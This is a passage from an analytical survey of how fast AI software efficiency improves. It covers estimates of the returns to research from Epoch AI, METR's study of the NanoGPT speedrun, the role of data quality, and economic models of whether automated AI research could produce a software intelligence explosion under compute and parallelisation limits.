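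The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the extrapolation also extends to thousands of times more compute than any of the experiments used. Better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

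Progress in small models has been slower than tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the time needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000, with the $73 it cost to train a model of similar ability seven years later. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better data for 8, and software better fitted to the hardware for 2.5. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and offers the breakdown only as a plausibility check. These figures also leave out most post-training, so scale may not be the only reason they are low.

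### Better data

Models kept improving in 2025 although, according to Ho, training compute grew little that year. Gains that depend on training scale cannot easily explain this improvement, and better data is a more likely explanation. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from better data. GPT-2's training data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter text much more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text for new ones.

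Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while changing the design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

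Careful filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. They also note that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models cannot show. However, they used only text from public collections, so they did not measure the value of expert-written or AI-generated examples.

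Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, attributes a smaller effect to data quality. GPT-2's developers had a small text collection and probably trained on it ten times or more, which is inefficient. A recent reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached the same score on one test with about a tenth as much text, but part of that saving came from avoiding the repetition. Gundlach suspects that better text accounted for a factor of only 2 to 4.

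The estimate of r depends on how developers obtained the better data. Ho and Whitfill's input includes the salaries and experiments needed to develop a new filtering method, but not payments to outside experts. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. As an illustration, if the correct weight for data in OpenAI's research input were 20% and spending on it had grown by 2.0 a year in log terms, total input would have grown by 1.32 a year instead of 1.15. The value of r would then be 0.83 with a threefold annual gain and 1.7 with a tenfold one.

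### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, provides a much more detailed record of effort and progress, though for a tiny model. Entrants try to train a language model with about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The text and hardware stay the same, so better data and faster chips cannot contribute. By April 2026, entrants had set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold gain.

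Gundlach estimates that almost all of this gain came from doing less computation, and only a factor of about 1.1 from using the processors more fully. The first entrants started with a design close to that of GPT-2 and could add five years of published improvements, which makes the pace look far faster than in the rest of the field. Spread over the period since 2019, the gain is about 1.6 times a year.

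METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the contest in April and July 2026 to find out how many hours of human work each 1% gain in speed had taken. Entrants publish their code but not their hours, so METR used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate them. For each record, the model read the code changes and the discussion around them, then estimated how long the research, programming and experiments would have taken one experienced engineer. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record.

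METR checked these estimates by interviewing two of the most successful entrants about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on gains that added up to 9.8%. The language model's total for the same records was much lower, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62). For individual records, the model's estimates agreed poorly with the entrants' memories. One entrant reported 40 hours of reading and experiments for a change that the model estimated at about 7 hours.

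After the correction, the 82 records represent about 1,650 hours of work. From early 2025, when entrants had used up most of the easy borrowed ideas, each 1% gain took about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, METR rounds this to $2,500. Earlier gains cost about $200 per 1%.

### Borrowed and invented ideas

METR also classified the records by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the total speedup, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied mainly on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones up to March 2026. The language model estimated that a borrowed idea took about 2 hours per 1% gain and an invented one about eight times as long.

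Borrowed ideas take entrants little time because someone else has already done most of the research. For example, one entrant gained about 30% by switching to a new software library for a transformer's attention calculations. The contest's total excludes the hours spent writing that library and trying ideas that failed. An r based only on entrants' hours would therefore be too high for a period in which they mostly borrowed.

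The factor of eight is uncertain. METR told the language model that inventing a technique requires more exploration than importing one, so the factor may partly reflect that instruction. The figures entrants gave in interviews do not show an eightfold difference. Three of the six records drew on published work and took about 17 hours per 1% gain, while the other three took about 13. However, six records are too few to settle the matter, and two of the three borrowed ideas needed adapting.

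### Why a flat β proves little

METR found no clear change in the hours needed for each 1% gain as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. With λ = 1, the Jones law implies that the effort needed for a 1% gain is proportional to A^β. If A doubles and this effort stays the same, then 2^β = 1, so β is zero and r is infinite. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

One doubling is too short a range to measure β well. The table shows how much the effort per 1% gain should rise for different values of β.

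| β, if λ = 1 | Rise in hours per 1% gain when speed doubles | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | infinite |
| 0.1 | 7% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The estimates of hours are too rough to distinguish between the first three rows. In the interviews alone, the effort per 1% gain ranged from about 4 hours to more than 50. A gradual rise in failed attempts would also be hard to detect, because the language model was given only the code that worked. If a 50% rise in effort per 1% gain went undetected, the true β is about 0.6 and r is about 1.7.

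The two entrants METR interviewed said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become scarcer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. If an hour of work achieved more in 2026 than in 2025, the task became harder even though the hours needed for each 1% gain stayed constant. At least four records are credited to AI agents as well as people, and METR does not know how much computing those agents used.

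Using the whole contest gives a completely different answer. Entrants spent about a fifth of their estimated hours on the first 15-fold gain and the rest on reaching 33-fold. With λ = 1, the exact solution of the Jones law requires

(33^β − 1) / (15^β − 1) = 5

which gives a β of about 2 and an r of about 0.5. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the early hours leave out the research behind borrowed ideas and so make early progress look too cheap. A longer run of mostly original records would give a better estimate. If β is 0.5, the effort per 1% gain would more than triple during another tenfold speedup, which would be much easier to detect than a 41% rise. Entrants would by then be training the model in about 8 seconds.

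## What the estimates imply if AI does the research

In most of the cases so far, people did the research, so better software did not enlarge the workforce that improved it. If AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers can make the software more efficient still. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in hardware.

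### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, K. Let A be the amount of research that one unit of compute can do. The research input is then I = KA, and the Jones law becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = θ (KA)^λ A^(−β) = θ K^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling A doubles the research input, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

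Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Time each doubling takes | r |
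|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2 and 2 months | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the bottom row, however, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The Jones law gives the same kind of result. If A starts by growing at a rate g₀ and r is above 1, A becomes infinite after a time

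T = 1 / ((λ − β) g₀)

With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a starting rate of 50% a year, that takes four years. With β = 2 instead, growth would slow from 50% to 17% a year over those four years. No real technology can improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do research.

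Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three AI fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The data mainly determine r, which is about 1.39 here. Lower values of λ with the same r give a much slower acceleration:

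| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

These times leave out the jump in research effort when AI systems first take over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work. That would equal 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. They may need far more, because the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, as Eth and Davidson note.

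Such a jump could cause a burst of progress even if r is below 1. If efficiency doubled in the first month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in ten months before progress became much slower.

### Which kind of efficiency counts

In this derivation, A has to measure how efficiently a company can run AI researchers. None of the estimates in the earlier cases measures this directly. Some measured the running time of programs that do no research, such as chess engines, and the others measured the compute or experience needed for training. Epoch AI acknowledges that training efficiency and sample efficiency do not exactly match the quantity the model uses.

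Training efficiency can still matter, because improving it lets a company train a more capable system on the same computers. Chan and colleagues show that the threshold is again r = 1 if the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency multiplies the effective number of researchers by only 1.41, I is proportional to the square root of A, and the threshold rises to r = 2. The threshold would be below 1 if a more capable system could do research that no number of weaker ones could.

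Tadepalli uses a more suitable measure, the compute a trained model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, imply that software efficiency by this measure grew by 1.17 a year in log terms. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by about 0.86 a year, so the growth ratio is 1.36. The efficiency growth rate comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three slower estimates of training efficiency to reach his central value of 1.07.

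### Eth and Davidson's case for a high r

Eth and Davidson argue that r has probably been above 1 for AI software. Of the estimates in the survey by Erdil and colleagues, they consider the one for computer vision, about 1.4, the most relevant. They also give a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. This second estimate is weak evidence because few programmers design new algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

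Eth and Davidson then adjust for progress that the estimates miss. They suggest that counting gains from post-training and from techniques that make models run faster, on top of those from better training methods, could raise r by up to a factor of two. They add that improvements in AI systems' capabilities, rather than their efficiency, could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4. For comparison, Davidson's earlier estimates for computer hardware were about 7 in general and 5 for graphics processors.

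These adjustments are judgements, and they may overlap, because developers often use a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable model. All the estimates also come from years when researchers had more and more compute, so Eth and Davidson make a large downward adjustment for a world with fixed hardware, to a range of 0.5 to 2. Their case for an r above 1 is therefore much stronger for past research than for the fixed-hardware situation in the derivation.

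### If experiments need compute

Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, and Epoch AI suggests that this may be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Some new methods also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

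Here T is training compute. Better software raises capability only until A reaches T, and further improvements have no effect until the company gets more compute. But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for other methods, though past data cannot show how many exist.

Compute also matters because researchers need it for experiments. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute, E, for experiments, and combines it with AI labour:

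I = E^ε (KA)^(1−ε)

where ε is the weight on experiments. Substituting this into the Jones law makes growth proportional to A^((1−ε)λ − β), so progress accelerates only if

(1 − ε) r > 1

Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which means dividing r by three. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6. Applying the same correction to Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would give 0.3 to 1.3.

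Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and better software makes experiments cheaper. If a company can train a given model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Experiments and AI labour then both grow in proportion to A, and the threshold returns to r = 1. The table shows the threshold when experiments have a weight of two thirds:

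| Effect of doubling A on the number of useful experiments | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 |
| 41% more | 1.5 |
| Twice as many | 1 |

The top row applies if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. On fixed hardware, a company can run only a limited number of these, however good its software is. Davidson doubts that such experiments are essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments near that size than they could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

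This is good evidence against the top row, but it does not establish the bottom row. The compute available for smaller experiments grew throughout those ten years, and nobody has observed rapid software progress without such growth.

### How far labour can replace compute

Giving each input a constant weight assumes that AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, however severe. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relax this assumption with a model that includes an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research compute and labour. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the original threshold of r = 1 to apply. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

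Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute, and the slope is σ. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

They then repeated the analysis assuming that research needs experiments close to frontier size. Compute became much cheaper over the period, but frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour cannot replace experiments at all.

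The second estimate is less informative than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had research compute data for only one company in one year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Controlling for training compute therefore leaves no variation in research compute, and the result depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

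Davidson's essay considers what a low σ would mean in practice. If labour and compute now matter equally and compute stays fixed, unlimited AI labour could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| σ | Maximum speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries correspond to values of σ from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson thinks it is implausible that unlimited labour would speed up AI progress less than tenfold. It could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Factories also have no close equivalent to running a small-scale experiment. He therefore expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1, and argues that compute would not constrain progress much in the early stages. The constraint might still be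 noticeable, because with σ at 0.83 a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times if σ is 1.

A commenter on the essay criticises the formula for treating labour and compute symmetrically. A company with today's staff but only an abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would make its research just a few times faster. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

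### Limits on parallel research

Under the Jones law, a company with enough researchers can make progress as fast as it likes. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible because a project can use only so many workers at once. A factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring every engineer in the world, since someone has to design each improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

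Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing and coordinating research, such as software that lets a team of AI agents share results. The effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. If coordination improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, r = 1 remains the threshold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

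An r above 1 is thus necessary in Trammell's model but not sufficient. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies need no training and can share everything they know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain, after which the limit could bind again. Existing data provide little evidence on the question, because human research teams have never grown nearly this fast. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested models of this kind only at growth rates of a few per cent a year. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to speed up the training of a small language model. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming scarcer.

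Training time is another limit, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute. Capability would then grow less from one model to the next, but Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

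### Is progress already sustaining itself?

All these arguments concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's partly automated research is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as faster and faster progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Their condition is

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

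They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They measure the other quantities in logs. They estimate from the scores of past models that each unit of log efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5. They set r to 1, assuming software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. One extra point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

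To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If the effect in early 2025 was close to zero, as the evidence at the time suggested, productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, so they conclude that progress was probably not yet sustaining itself.

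The 9% figure is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate their gains, and labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total research effort by only 3% per point.

But the threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Estimates of software progress currently differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

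The effect of each point is probably increasing, because a model that can complete whole projects saves more work than one that only suggests lines of code. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they caution that it might be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code faster. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of a training run, even unlimited progress on that part can at most halve the total cost.

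### Efficiency and capability

In the simplest model, enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption and divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce must cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must exceed 1.

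Tadepalli's return for efficiency is his central estimate of r, 1.07. To measure capability, he uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. His estimate of the return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

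Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their uncertainty ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, although he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

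The result for capability depends on whether the test tasks resemble real AI research. If research involves a larger share of very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so 49% could be too high even if all the inputs are right.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish efficiency from capability and list reasons why the true r could differ from existing estimates. The growth in compute probably made the estimates too high, the omission of post-training and better tools probably made them too low, and the choice of which researchers to count could have pushed them in either direction. Chan and colleagues do not estimate the size of these errors, so it is unclear whether they cancel out.

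### How estimates of r get reused

Other models of AI progress use these values of r. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, takes its returns to software research, 1.25, from the survey by Erdil and colleagues. In the model, software research raises effective compute, which automates more work, increases output and pays for more research. Users can enter a different value, but the survey's estimates for software range from 0.83 for chess to 3.54 for SAT solvers. A value of 1.25 is only just above the threshold, and would be too low for software progress to accelerate if hardware were fixed and experiments had a weight of more than 20%.

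Estimates that look separate often share data. The computer-vision estimate that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant relies on the nine-month doubling time, which is also one of Tadepalli's inputs. If that doubling time is too short, the computer-vision estimate and Tadepalli's are both too high.
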